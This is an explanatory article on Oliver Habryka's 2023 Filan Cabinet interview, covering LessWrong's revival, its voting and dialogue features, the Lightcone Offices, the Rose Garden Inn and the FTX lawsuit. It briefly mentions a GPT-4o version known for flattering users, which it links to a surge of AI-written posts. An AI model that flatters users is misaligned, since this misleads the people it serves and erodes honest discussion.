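# Oliver Habryka on LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure: the Filan Cabinet interview of February 2023

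## The interview and the revival of LessWrong

Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, a small organisation in Berkeley, California, that runs the internet forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum in 2009 around his essays on reasoning, and it has become a main venue for discussing the risks of artificial intelligence. On 5 February 2023 the podcast The Filan Cabinet published a interview with Habryka as its sixth episode, which lasts 1 hour 59 minutes. Habryka and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed the revival of LessWrong, Lightcone's move into offices and a hotel, dishonesty in organisations close to Lightcone, and ways to make communities more truthful. Filan had released 18 episodes by April 2026, the latest in December 2025, and Habryka appears only in this one.

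Filan was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. On his main podcast, AXRP (the AI X-risk Research Podcast), he interviews researchers about their work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. On The Filan Cabinet he talks to anyone he likes, and earlier guests included a Presbyterian pastor and a cryptocurrency developer. He wrote in *Announcing The Filan Cabinet* that he aims to help the audience understand how his guests see things. In keeping with that aim, he asks Habryka for examples and sometimes objects, but does not cross-examine him.

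Filan also had ties to Habryka, which he disclosed at the start of the interview. Habryka had made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on existential risk, and Filan had received money from it. Habryka had taken no direct part in the decisions to fund Filan, but he had not recused himself. Lightcone also let Filan use its Berkeley offices free of charge.

Filan did not plan a transcript because he estimated that one would cost him about $270 and take two to four hours of his time, and he preferred to make more episodes with less polish. A LessWrong user, MondSemmel, offered to make one for at most $200, and Lightcone offered to pay. MondSemmel transcribed the recording with speech-recognition software, corrected the text by hand and cut the filler words. Square brackets mark editorial repairs, and timestamps mark passages that remained unclear. The transcript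 is therefore more reliable for Habryka's meaning than for his exact wording.

Several other organisations come up in the conversation. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where Habryka worked during college, is one of its central organisations. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the movement's largest funder. FTX was Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, whose Future Fund financed many EA and AI safety projects until the exchange collapsed in November 2022, three months before the episode came out. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques in workshops and was for years the legal parent of Habryka's team.

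### How the forum declined

Before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. According to Habryka, Yudkowsky wrote so many essays there that Hanson suggested he start his own site, and he did, taking many friends with him. The essays, known as the Sequences, became LessWrong's founding document. Yudkowsky's long fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, finished in 2015, then brought in many more readers.

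Habryka dated Yudkowsky's withdrawal to some time after 2015 and linked it to the quarrel over "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment by a user named Roko about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. The order of events cannot be right, because the quarrel broke out in 2010. A commenter on *Leaving beta*, a site announcement of March 2018, also remembered Roko as a major contributor of the early days. The LessWrong entry on the EA Forum, a sister site for effective altruists, dates Yudkowsky's turn to fan fiction to around 2013 and says that Scott Alexander, LessWrong's other star writer, started his own blog at about the same time. Habryka himself later gave an earlier date. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, an appeal for donations on Manifund, he wrote that Yudkowsky and his colleagues stopped maintaining the site around 2012.

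So the forum went without its founder's attention for roughly four years before the crisis Habryka described next. It is less clear how far the forum had already declined. According to the EA Forum entry, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, but according to Habryka's appeal, activity peaked in 2015 and was down to a quarter of that level a year later.

One man caused the crisis. Habryka recalled someone who made hundreds of fake accounts a day and used them to vote down people he disliked. This was a user with the pseudonym Eugine Nier, whom a moderator had banned years before. According to a commenter on *Moderator action*, the notice of that ban, he admitted that he was trying to drive people off the site. He continued after the ban. *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin* (Kuro5hin was an earlier discussion site that had withered) describes how its writer logged in during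 the summer of 2016 to find a score of minus 15. Four harmless comments were at minus 10 each, apparently because they appeared in a thread by another user whom the attacker was targeting. The writer said this had been going on for months or even years, and gave a 50% chance of leaving by the end of the year.

On 1 December 2016 the administrators switched off downvoting. Vaniver (2016), in *Downvotes temporarily disabled*, called this a stopgap until they had a way to see who had voted on which comment. Vaniver is the user name of Matthew Graves, who was by then organising the site's upkeep. When a reader suggested reserving downvotes for users with some standing, Graves replied that even a threshold of 1,000 points of karma, the site's running score of votes received, might leave the attacker with twenty usable accounts. That guess covers only well-established accounts, so it neither confirms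 nor refutes Habryka's figure of hundreds a day.

Filan was puzzled that software from Reddit, a huge discussion site, should be so defenceless. Habryka answered that Reddit had suffered from the same problem and had fixed it around 2018 or 2019, but LessWrong ran on a much older copy of the code. He guessed that the copy dated from 2013, then from 2011. The team's announcement of June 2017, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, gives the date as "circa 2009", which fits better because the forum opened that year. The copy was also hard to repair. In a comment on *Downvotes temporarily disabled*, a professional programmer described spending several hours on the simplest function he could find, one that stores a single number for a user, without managing to trace how its parts connected. He wrote that getting all the components to run on one's own machine was already a full-time job.

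### The rewrite

Graves had tried to save the site before Habryka arrived. By general consent, the community had given him authority over LessWrong as its "benevolent dictator for life". But in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (September 2017), he wrote that he had spent two years organising improvements without some of the core skills and had never been able to make the work his top priority.

Habryka had just left CEA and was wondering what to do with his life. On a long walk with Graves on New Year's Eve, he said that he might revive LessWrong and learned that Graves was the person to ask. Graves had no plans for the site and said yes. Habryka found it a close decision, because he was also considering building a community around forecasting. In the interview he dated the conversation once to 2017 and once to late 2016. The last day of 2016 fits the other evidence, because Graves wrote in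 September 2017 that they had talked "earlier this year", and Habryka had by then been working on the site for about four months.

By his own account, Habryka was not very good at coding when he began, and some of the code he wrote in the first year was still slowing the site down in 2023. The money came from an $80,000 CEA grant and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who also helped with the programming. Ben Pace worked with Habryka full-time, and Raymond Arnold worked part-time. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the team registered a temporary address, lesserwrong.com, on 30 May 2017 and posted its plans there on 18 June. The open beta followed on 20 September.

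The old site stayed up in the meantime. The team let users who had at least 1,000 karma when the beta was announced vote on whether the new forum should take over the lesswrong.com address. The only alternative was a static archive of old essays, because Trike, the company that hosted the old site, was struggling to apply security patches and wanted to be rid of it. According to the *LW migration announcement*, 102 of the 376 eligible users voted to move and 15 to archive, which is 87 percent in favour on a turnout of under a third. The switch took place on 22 March 2018.

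### The problem of trust

Filan asked what had mattered besides moderation tools. Habryka answered that earlier revivals had failed because of a lack of trust. Writers put effort into a forum only if they trust the people who run it to still be looking after the writing years later, and those people put in that effort only if good writers come. In his interviews with users, they most often said they didn't contribute because they expected the site to decline. If all of a forum's writers expect this, their expectation causes the decline.

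He compared this to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, though he complained that people overuse the term. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and only the prospect of further rounds can give them a reason to cooperate. LessWrong's problem was a little different, because an author who was confident that the maintainers would do their part had no reason not to write. Suppose that a post takes *c* in effort and is worth *v* if the site stays healthy, which the author thinks has probability *p*. Writing is worthwhile when *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. The same calculation applies to the maintainers, with *p* as the chance that enough authors contribute. The forum thrives if both sides start out hopeful and dies if both start out doubtful, and either outcome sustains itself. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters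 who can catch a stag only by working together.

A promise to cooperate is worthless in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by breaking it, but in a stag hunt one side can lead the other to cooperate by committing first, if the other side believes the commitment. Habryka therefore promised many of the core contributors that he would keep LessWrong healthy and running for five years from the time he started. He made the promise believable through visible work. Readers who noticed that the site kept changing and improving concluded, he said, that somebody was taking care of it, as they would in a clean house. Economists would call the work a costly signal, since someone who planned to give up in six months would be unlikely to do it. He added that he was not sure how he felt about this in retrospect.

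The public record supports Habryka's diagnosis better than his five-year figure. The June 2017 announcement promises upkeep "for many years to come" and does not mention five. This doesn't contradict Habryka, who spoke of a promise to particular people. In September 2017 he attributed the decline to the lack of anyone with the motivation, mandate and resources to prevent it. He also admitted that he had put off his own work for months in the vague hope that Arbital, another platform in development, would solve the problem. Arbital's plan fell through. His delay shows how a half-promise from one project can hold back others, and why he wanted his own promise to be definite.

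A simpler explanation is that the old software was broken and Habryka replaced it. He gave this some support when he told Filan that there was basically no way to save the site without technical repairs. The new code gave moderators powers they had lacked, including the power to cancel a user's past and future votes. It was also good enough for CEA to choose it for the EA Forum. CEA's *EA Forum 2.0 initial announcement* explained that the technology of its own site was nearing the end of its life.

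But the software cannot fully explain the revival. Switching off downvotes took away the attacker's main weapon nine months before the open beta, yet by Habryka's account things on the old site remained "pretty sad". Nor did users return because the new site was pleasant to use. In the comments on *Leaving beta*, one user called the comment editor "unacceptably broken" because it mangled any link that contained an underscore. Others found the pages slow, or read the forum only through GreaterWrong, an alternative interface that an outside programmer had built. One user disliked the new design and had stayed away until GreaterWrong appeared, but still voted for the move because the conversation had come back. A trust problem would produce this pattern, since people would put up with bad tools once they expected others to be there. However, the comments come only from people who had already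 returned, and most of the eligible veterans did not vote.

Two other causes, content and staff, are harder to separate from the promise. According to the EA Forum entry, the relaunch coincided with Yudkowsky publishing his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the site, chapter by chapter, and a founder's return would have drawn readers to almost any forum. Alexander had argued in 2017 that LessWrong declined largely because nobody else could do what Yudkowsky did, and that revivals that only tried to break the vicious circle were doomed. Graves attributed the progress of 2017 to people who could work on the site full-time, and their work both improved the software and kept the promise.

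The forum did recover. Nuño Sempere independently concluded this when he reviewed several organisations in the field in 2021, and Habryka claims in his Manifund appeal that most measures have grown three to nine times since 2018. That growth is counted from after the relaunch and includes years when interest in AI was rising fast, so it is weak evidence about what brought people back. Most likely, the repairs were necessary and worked because authors believed someone would stay to maintain them. Nobody measured whether a five-year pledge did more to convince them than seeing paid staff at work every day.

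Filan asked whether the pledge was about over, and Habryka agreed that it was. It had expired in 2022 if counted from his first months of work, and if counted from the switch of March 2018, it had about six weeks left when the episode appeared. Habryka had handed the daily running of the site to a colleague, Ruben Bloom, about a year and a half earlier. He said he had no interest in letting LessWrong go, though in later appeals to donors he warned that Lightcone might have to shut down. He told Filan that he might renew the pledge but was rethinking his next few years.

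## What LessWrong is good for and how to improve it

When Filan asked what was good about LessWrong, Habryka gave two motives, preventing human extinction and helping people to think better. He considered LessWrong by far the best place to discuss whether AI might end humanity, and he thought this was partly because of its focus on reasoning. The Sequences were still probably his favourite piece of writing, though he admitted that some of the essays relied on psychology experiments that have not held up, such as the Stanford prison experiment.

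### The case for the forum

His most concrete evidence was the skills he had gained. When he first read LessWrong, he struggled with probability questions that he now finds trivial. He also learned to estimate quantities that look unknowable, such as the number of carpenters in Berkeley. This mattered because he was managing building work at a hotel there. When contractors quoted a time or a price, he made his own estimate, and more than half of his estimates differed from theirs by a factor of two or three. When he asked about the gap, they explained what he had missed in half of the cases and conceded that he was right in the other half.

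By those figures, he caught a serious error in at least a quarter of the quotes. But he was speaking from memory, and contractors have reasons to agree with a paying client. He also said that physics students pick up the same habit, so the story is better evidence that estimation is useful than that people need LessWrong to learn it.

Habryka also valued the forum because a reasoned post there can change what people work on. He recalled Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what is intended), saying that when he wanted something to happen, he wrote a post arguing for it, and surprisingly often somebody solved the problem. When Filan asked for examples, Habryka tentatively named Christiano's ideas about debate, which he thought had influenced work by Geoffrey Irving and others. He was more confident about careers, and said that hundreds and probably thousands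 of people had changed theirs because of what they read. Posts on the site persuaded Habryka himself that software engineering was a good career, especially in the United States, where he could expect to earn 150,000 to 250,000 a year soon after graduating, compared with 50,000 to 70,000 in Germany.

Habryka also argued that in most of the world, people speak mainly to improve their own or their allies' reputations, and telling the truth comes second. He gave the example of hospitals, which resist studies comparing their doctors because those at the top of a hierarchy have little to gain from new information about who is good. He thought writers on LessWrong more often meant to inform, though when Filan asked whether the site really suffered less from reputation management, he answered, "A bit." As a teenager, he had watched two commenters there argue about why some things keep getting more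 expensive, until one of them looked at the evidence and admitted being wrong. He wrote to a friend in capital letters that he had just seen someone change their mind on the internet.

His main example of the opposite was the New York Times. He said internal documents showed its head editors choosing a conclusion for a quarter or a year, such as one that would hurt Silicon Valley's influence on the media, and then having others find articles to support it. When several readers of the transcript asked which documents he meant, Habryka pointed to a screenshot on Twitter and said he could not find the full story, which he thought he had first heard from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Another commenter quoted a former film editor of the paper, who described reporters in 2004 looking for stories to match what the staff called "the narrative". This account is evidence of the general practice, but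 it contradicts Habryka's view that the paper used to do this less than its rivals. His specific claim about recent documents remains unsupported.

Habryka said of LessWrong as a school of rationality that "on a cosmic scale, it sucks". He thought that a society determined to teach people to think would have something like LessWrong, but would not rely on it for most of the teaching. The site had no exercises and no active community of people practising together, and text gives a learner less feedback than conversation does. He claimed only that LessWrong was a bit better than the rest of the world at not making people's thinking worse.

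### Reach and reasoning

Much of the later evidence comes from an appeal for donations that Lightcone Infrastructure published in December 2025. Lightcone needed about $2 million to get through the following year, so it had good reason to present the site favourably. It counted 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views on LessWrong in 2025, with almost twice as many users as in previous years. Habryka wrote in the appeal that ideas from LessWrong had clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which he listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. He quoted Matt Clifford, the chair of the British research agency ARIA, who was struck that people in China sorted the risks of AI much as a LessWrong post would, but did not know how much of the resemblance was causal.

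The effect on teaching is easier to trace. Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment research. According to Habryka, newcomers in 2017 needed more than 200 hours to get into the field from public material, if they could do it at all. By 2020 they needed 20 to 30 hours. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching material "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". This is one researcher's impression, and 3 out of 10 is still low.

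Two surveys by Open Philanthropy are a more independent check, although it was also one of Lightcone's funders. It asked people it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks what had helped them. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. From the first survey, it estimated how much each organisation had spent per unit of impact, giving more weight to respondents whose work it expected to matter more. By this estimate, LessWrong spent $46 per unit, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, spent less, at $9. In 2023, about 40 respondents put LessWrong among their top four influences and about 45 named Yudkowsky's writing, compared with 125 for 80,000 Hours.

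Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, considered the surveys good evidence that LessWrong had affected careers. But he said they were unlikely to detect harm, because they reached people who had already benefited from something, and that the same discussions might have gone better on another platform. One donor, a former philosophy student, said the harm could outweigh all the good the site has done if politicians come to associate the dangers of AI with "nerdy weirdos" instead of esteemed professors.

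None of this measures whether readers reason better. CFAR, which offers the kind of practice Habryka found lacking on LessWrong, cost six times as much per unit of impact, but that may only mean workshops are expensive or careers are the wrong measure of them. In the appeal, Habryka suggested asking whether the site had paid early attention to things that later proved important, and he listed deep learning, cryptocurrency, Covid and prediction markets. He conceded that this was not a great test, and his list includes only successes, without counting enthusiasms that came to nothing.

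A self-described sceptic on the LessWrong team was more doubtful. *Are we full of bullshit?* (December 2025) invites users to re-evaluate old posts, on the grounds that the site mostly discusses questions that no experiment can easily settle. Its writer argued that even where researchers can run experiments on AI models, it is unclear how much the results reveal about whether and how AI would kill everyone. So there is good evidence that LessWrong has changed what people work on, but little evidence beyond personal testimony that it has improved their thinking.

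### Names, essays and votes

Habryka attributed much of the quality of discussion to trust between regular users. People had often suggested that he hide the name on each comment for its first 24 hours, so that readers would judge it on its merits. He refused, because an author who receives an objection has to decide whether replying is worth the effort. The author can tell from a familiar name whether the objector has done good work before or is likely to start a fruitless quarrel. The drawback is that people can then rely on reputation instead of argument, which is the fault he found with other institutions.

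The team once tried hiding authors' names, in the first of the site's annual votes on its best posts. In a comment on *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (December 2024), an organiser explained that the team had since moved towards helping people sort through the posts efficiently. Voters recognise the authors anyway once they start reading.

Filan asked how LessWrong compared with communities of forecasters, who practise the probabilistic thinking that the Sequences recommend. Habryka replied that they were largely the same people. One of his programmers, Jim Babcock, had ranked third on the forecasting site Metaculus. But members of a forecasting site can discuss only forecasts there. Someone who wants to change the community's norms, or work out what makes some forecasters better than others, needs another format.

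He had a similar objection to argument maps, diagrams of how claims support or oppose one another, because many points don't fit into one. Essays can express almost anything, so he wanted the site's content to be "essay-complete". This is a good reason not to build a forum on maps or forecasts alone, though either could be useful alongside essays. Filan pointed out that forecasters also have personal blogs. Habryka agreed that blogs might in principle have made LessWrong unnecessary, but said they lacked basic tools such as shared voting.

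A drawback of voting is that two people arguing in a comment section are really addressing the audience, because readers vote on every comment. Habryka compared them to presidential candidates, who pick apart each other's points with no interest in changing each other's minds. Filan recognised this from debates about Christianity that he watches as a hobby, where the standard advice is not to try to persuade the opponent.

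### From debates to dialogues

Habryka therefore wanted a format in which invited people could debate in public without votes on each reply. His models were an old exchange of essays between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how fast AI would advance, and a series of conversations organised by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation. The MIRI conversations took place on the chat service Discord, and he estimated that getting a transcript into LessWrong's editor took two to three hours. He wanted users to be able to press a button, invite someone and start. He especially hoped that leaders in effective altruism and AI alignment would use the format to discuss the lessons of FTX, because anyone who posted about FTX at the time faced a crowd of angry commenters.

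The team announced a first version in *New LW Feature: "Debates"* and opened the format to everyone in October 2023, now called dialogues. According to *Announcing Dialogues*, participants write in a shared document where they can watch each other type. Habryka advised them to publish after three or four substantial exchanges and then continue if readers liked the result. The team had run about ten dialogues by then. In one of them, Habryka and a colleague discussed how to work in "an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world", which is close to the conversation he had hoped for. Although he had blamed the audience for turning conversations into performances, he also advised users to look for partners willing to publish, because many people find that a long private conversation has too little payoff.

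The EA Forum adopted the format in November 2023, as *Introducing Dialogues + Donation Debate Week* records. LessWrong also began to pair users up, through a system described in *New LessWrong feature* (2023). Users ticked the names of people they would like to talk to, and the site revealed only mutual ticks. The idea came from conferences, where the best conversations often happen in the hallways. However, one user who rarely voted found that he could probably guess who had ticked him. Another would have accepted almost any invitation but had no topic to propose, so he or she ticked nobody. A third felt too ignorant to message any of the suggested partners.

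Dialogues did not become a common way to use the site. Only 20% of respondents to the 2023 LessWrong user survey said they knew how to make one, despite the team's heavy promotion of the feature, according to the prediction market *In the 2024 LessWrong survey, what percentage of respondents will know how to make a dialogue?* Dialogues were not among the three biggest coding projects that Lightcone listed for 2025, and it is unclear how many people still write them.

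### Quadratic voting in the annual review

Filan also asked about mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good collective result. Habryka's colleague Jacob Lagerros had worked with people in the field and found that they had many good ideas but nobody who understood interfaces. Habryka called this the field's main bottleneck. A voting rule can only combine the preferences people enter, and people enter the wrong ones if the form confuses them.

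He offered LessWrong's annual review as a case where his team had done better. According to the LessWrong entry on the review, users spend two weeks each winter nominating posts that are one to two years old, four weeks reviewing them and two weeks on a final vote. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (December 2019) proposed the voting method, in which each voter has a fixed budget of points and each further vote for the same post uses more points than the last. If every vote used the same number of points, voters would do best to put all their points into their favourite post. The increase gives them a reason to spread their votes according to how much they value each post.

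On LessWrong, the first unit of strength costs 1 point, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so a vote of strength *n* costs (*n*² + *n*)/2. *2020 Review* (January 2022) sets the budget at 500 points and explains what happens to voters who overspend. The site divides all their costs by the same factor, so that the total comes to 500, and then works out how strong a vote each reduced cost would buy. Suppose someone votes on 63 posts and spends 550 points. The site divides each cost by 1.1:

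| Vote | Number of posts | Cost per post | Total cost | Strength after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 45 | 360 | 8.56 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 150 | 3.79 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.94 |

Overspending by 10% thus weakens each vote by only about 5 or 6%.

Negative votes use as much of a voter's budget as positive ones, which creates a loophole. A commenter on *2020 Review* calculated that a voter could mark down all 122 posts in that round by 1 and still have about three quarters of the budget left for favourites. In a comment on *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase* (January 2022), another user argued that this is desirable if the aim is to find posts that many people mildly approve of.

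Voters could once fine-tune the strength of each vote, but the team replaced this with seven buttons, from −9 to 9, because it did not think the extra precision was worth the complexity. Even with the simpler form, the mechanism does not matter to most voters. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (February 2026) counts 363 voters, of whom only 135 cast six or more votes. Five votes use at most 225 points, so the budget never forced the other 228 to choose, and for them the ballot was an ordinary rating scale. The team also multiplied each vote by a weight that rises with the user's karma, so voters with equal budgets could have unequal influence. A better form also cannot give people more time to read. Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and only 196 got both a review and a positive total.

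### AI-written submissions

In its December 2025 appeal, Lightcone reported that new content on LessWrong had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. Habryka linked a jump in rejected posts in March to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o known for flattering its users. Chatbots also sent hundreds to thousands of visitors a day to the site. Some of them might become good contributors, so the moderators still had to sift the submissions. A new moderation interface cut the time this took by about 40%, and the team added software to detect AI-written text.

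The old rule allowed AI assistance if authors spent at least a minute per 50 words, checked all the information and avoided the typical chatbot style. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) says this amounted to a ban, which the moderators enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. Under the new policy, authors must put any text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. They may still use AI for research, code and light editing. The site now automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detector, even those from established users, and the team said it would also lower the threshold.

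The argument for the policy is that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. They want to be able to ask why the author is so confident of a claim, but an author who let a chatbot phrase it may not be confident at all. One moderator went further and wanted AI-written text to look like a quotation, so that people skimming a post would not mistake it for the author's own words.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the policy treated careful authors the same as careless ones. He often dictates a draft, has an AI turn it into prose in his own style and then edits the result, and he thought the policy would have required him to label several of his popular posts. The moderators replied that these posts were fine and had scored zero on the detector, and that lightly edited dictation did not need a label. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they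 stood by a text as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that people were surprisingly bad at judging this for their own posts, and that users with high karma also got it wrong, though less often than newcomers.

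## From a website to an office and a hotel

By 2021 Habryka's team ran the AI Alignment Forum as well as LessWrong, wrote much of the code for the EA Forum and organised retreats. People used the name "LessWrong" for the site, the organisation and the team within it that worked on the site. Habryka recalled saying that the LessWrong team at LessWrong should build a certain LessWrong feature, and realising that the word meant something different each time. On 30 September 2021 the organisation announced a new name, Lightcone Infrastructure. But the month before, it had opened a shared workspace in Berkeley called the Lightcone Offices, which everyone shortened to "Lightcone", so the new name was ambiguous too.

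### Why a web team took up property

Habryka regularly asked researchers how LessWrong could serve them better, and over time fewer of their answers were about the site. They wanted help finding collaborators, or people to share an office with. He concluded that new features would no longer help their work much. Because he had not asked about offices, the answers are good evidence of what people wanted, but not evidence that sharing an office would improve anyone's research.

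He had also seen the problem as a grantmaker. The Long-Term Future Fund supported independent alignment researchers, who often worked at home without a mentor on a problem they believed could decide whether humanity survives. He said many became depressed and gave up within six months to a year. He said about half of PhD students are diagnosed with severe anxiety or depression during their studies, and guessed that the rate among independent alignment researchers was 60 to 70 percent.

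He had no survey behind the guess, and his figure for PhD students looks too high. In a 2021 systematic review, Emily Satinsky and colleagues pooled 16 studies and estimated that 24 percent of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression. Their estimate for anxiety, from nine studies, was 17 percent. Even if no student had both, the total would be 41 percent, including people with no diagnosis. However, most of these studies measured symptoms at a single point in time, and more students will be ill at some point over several years. Habryka's argument also does not depend on the exact numbers. If many PhD students struggle despite having supervisors and departments, people who have neither could well do worse.

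The third reason was the pandemic. Habryka thought LessWrong had been one of the best places to learn how dangerous Covid was, but a website could do little about it. He imagined a group that rented neighbouring houses, tested its members regularly and even made its own mRNA vaccine. By his account, ordinary researchers could have produced enough for 200 to 500 people in the middle of 2020. The houses and tests were more realistic than the vaccine. He named no one who had made one, and no one could have known then whether it worked, because the first large trials didn't report results until that November.

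He expected to need such a group again. He estimated that if AI with human-level general ability was 20 years away, five to ten of those years would be at least as crazy as 2020. He wanted a community that could look after itself in such years and act while everyone else was still working out what to do.

Filan asked whether the in-person work was mainly meant to promote rationality or to reduce existential risk. Habryka said it was definitely existential risk. Yudkowsky had told him he first imagined something like a 50-year plan to spread good reasoning through many professions, but AI now seemed too close for that. Habryka partly regretted the change. He thought people around him spent too much effort calculating how to steer the coming century and too little on staying sane.

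### The Lightcone Offices and the pull of Berkeley

Lightcone rented the offices from WeWork, which rents out furnished workspace at short notice, and had them running within three weeks. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) put the monthly costs at about $70,000 for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors. Including staff time, the total was about $1.4 million a year. They estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the space in a year and a half, including guests and people who came only for parties. More than 100 had roughly permanent access.

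Filan pointed out that anyone can join LessWrong, but not everyone can come to Berkeley and use Lightcone's buildings. Habryka thought some of this was unavoidable. People who share a building have to be choosier because one bad colleague, unlike one bad commenter, can destroy an organisation. To make up for this, he would have liked many small groups of 10 to 20 people, each with its own culture and funding. Instead, community life concentrated in Berkeley, and within Berkeley in the Lightcone Offices and a similar workspace called Constellation. He called this one of his biggest regrets.

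Filan discussed whether this was inevitable, noting that chains run many restaurants and four firms dominate consulting, but people do not all belong to three enormous families. Habryka replied that big cities contain many subcultures, so living close together does not by itself make people uniform. He blamed shared funding, because when many groups depend on one pool of money, somebody has to decide who gets what. Those who are absent expect to lose out, so they move to where the decisions are made, much as the location of the United Nations' headquarters shapes who has influence there. In Berkeley the money came mostly from Open Philanthropy and to a lesser extent from the FTX Future Fund. Charitable projects rarely earn enough to support themselves, so a group elsewhere could not easily do without these funders.

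If he was right, closing one office would not disperse the community, but having more independent funders might. Habryka did not separate the effect of money from Berkeley's other attractions, such as the AI companies across the bay and the friends and employers already there. His own offices had certainly added to Berkeley's appeal. In messages to office members, which *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces, he worried that he had entrenched a social hierarchy with little connection to what he valued. He also wrote that he had given in to pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, which he called probably a terrible mistake.

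### Why the offices closed

In late January 2023 Pace told the members that the offices would close on 24 March. The team had originally planned to move them into the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel it had just bought. Habryka explained that the offices were valuable only if the network of EA, rationality and alignment groups was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. In that case, almost anything that helped its members work faster would do good. He now thought the network was likely enough to be harmful that he could not justify spending so much on expanding it.

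Habryka had this doubt before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the collapse strengthened it. In October he had written a long list of worries, most of them about AI. He worried that people who feared AI had done much to bring about the three leading AI companies of the time, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about powerful AI seemed to make people keener to build it first. He was especially worried about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers had helped develop it, and he guessed that it had drawn a lot of investment into AI by making models useful as products, while also making unsafe models look safe.

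These claims are about what would have happened without the alignment community, and Habryka admitted he was very uncertain about some of them. He was also suspicious of his own motives, writing that people often feel alienated when their social circle becomes more professional and then find elaborate reasons to prefer the way things used to be.

Pace had more practical reasons, several of which would hold even if Habryka's fears were mistaken. Running two sites well would have taken at least a fifth of his week at each. Once Lightcone had promised people desks, it mostly had to leave them alone, so it could not experiment much with the culture. Trainees from SERI MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, had come for two and a half months, when a four-day workshop might have shown which of them deserved longer support. Few new projects came out of the offices, except between people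 who had long known each other. Pace also disliked that, over the previous year, he had chosen members mainly for their standing in the EA world, such as having funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and less for whether he admired their work.

Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there and 13 other members. He learned of benefits he had not known about and became more hopeful about building something similar. But he had interviewed the people who had gained most from the offices, and he did not change the decision.

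### Why Lightcone kept the hotel

Filan asked why Habryka would close the offices but keep the inn. Habryka answered that selling the inn would cost about $2 million in fees and expected losses. Lightcone had probably paid slightly more than the market price, and had since altered the buildings so much that a buyer would need to do more construction to reopen them as an ordinary hotel. The sale could also take a year of one employee's time. By contrast, he could set up something like the old offices again in about three months. He did not yet know what he wanted to build, so he thought it made sense to give up only what he could easily get back.

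He also said that the interest on the inn's loan was substantially lower than WeWork's rent for the same capacity. The published figures only partly support this. Interest on the inn is $1 million a year, while the offices' rent was about $840,000, so the inn is cheaper only relative to its size. WeWork's rent was about one and a half times what Lightcone thought it needed to pay, and the interest figure excludes taxes and repairs. Habryka later described the mortgage and rent as "quite comparable per square foot".

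Habryka wanted to grow more slowly at the inn than at the offices, where Lightcone had invited 200 people in the first week. He planned to start by using two of the buildings for retreats, with a different group almost every weekend, and to notice which groups had a culture he would like to keep. He would then add perhaps one regular member a month. When Filan pressed him for the most likely result, he predicted many events, visitors who stayed for a month or two, and a smaller version of the old offices.

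### The purchase and the FTX claim

Habryka told Filan that he signed the purchase agreement on 8 November 2022, when FTX was already in trouble. He later wrote on the EA Forum that the sale was completed on 4 November. The 4 November date is more likely to be right, because he gave it while answering detailed questions about a lawsuit over the money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, within a week of either date.

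Most of the money for the inn came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk. Lightcone owes about $20 million on the mortgage, of which about $3.5 million went into the renovation. FTX had put up a $1 million deposit, held in escrow, meaning a third party keeps the money until a sale goes through. The deposit was due to be returned to FTX just as the company collapsed. By Habryka's account, the escrow company could not reach anyone there, and the money stayed in escrow.

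The managers of the bankrupt exchange were trying to recover money for its creditors. *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11* (Keely, 2023) reported in October 2023 that they wanted records from CFAR, Lightcone's legal parent. They sued on 13 May 2024. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists as defendants CFAR, FTX's own foundation, and two companies with Lightcone in their names. Habryka had set up one of these, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., for future projects. He said that it had never done anything, and that the closest it had come was when he deposited $50 in its bank account.

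The suit sought to recover "fraudulent transfers". American bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim some payments from the two years before a bankruptcy, for instance if the payer meant to cheat its creditors, or was insolvent and got too little in return. The recipient need not have done anything wrong, so a charity may have to repay a grant that it accepted in good faith and has already spent.
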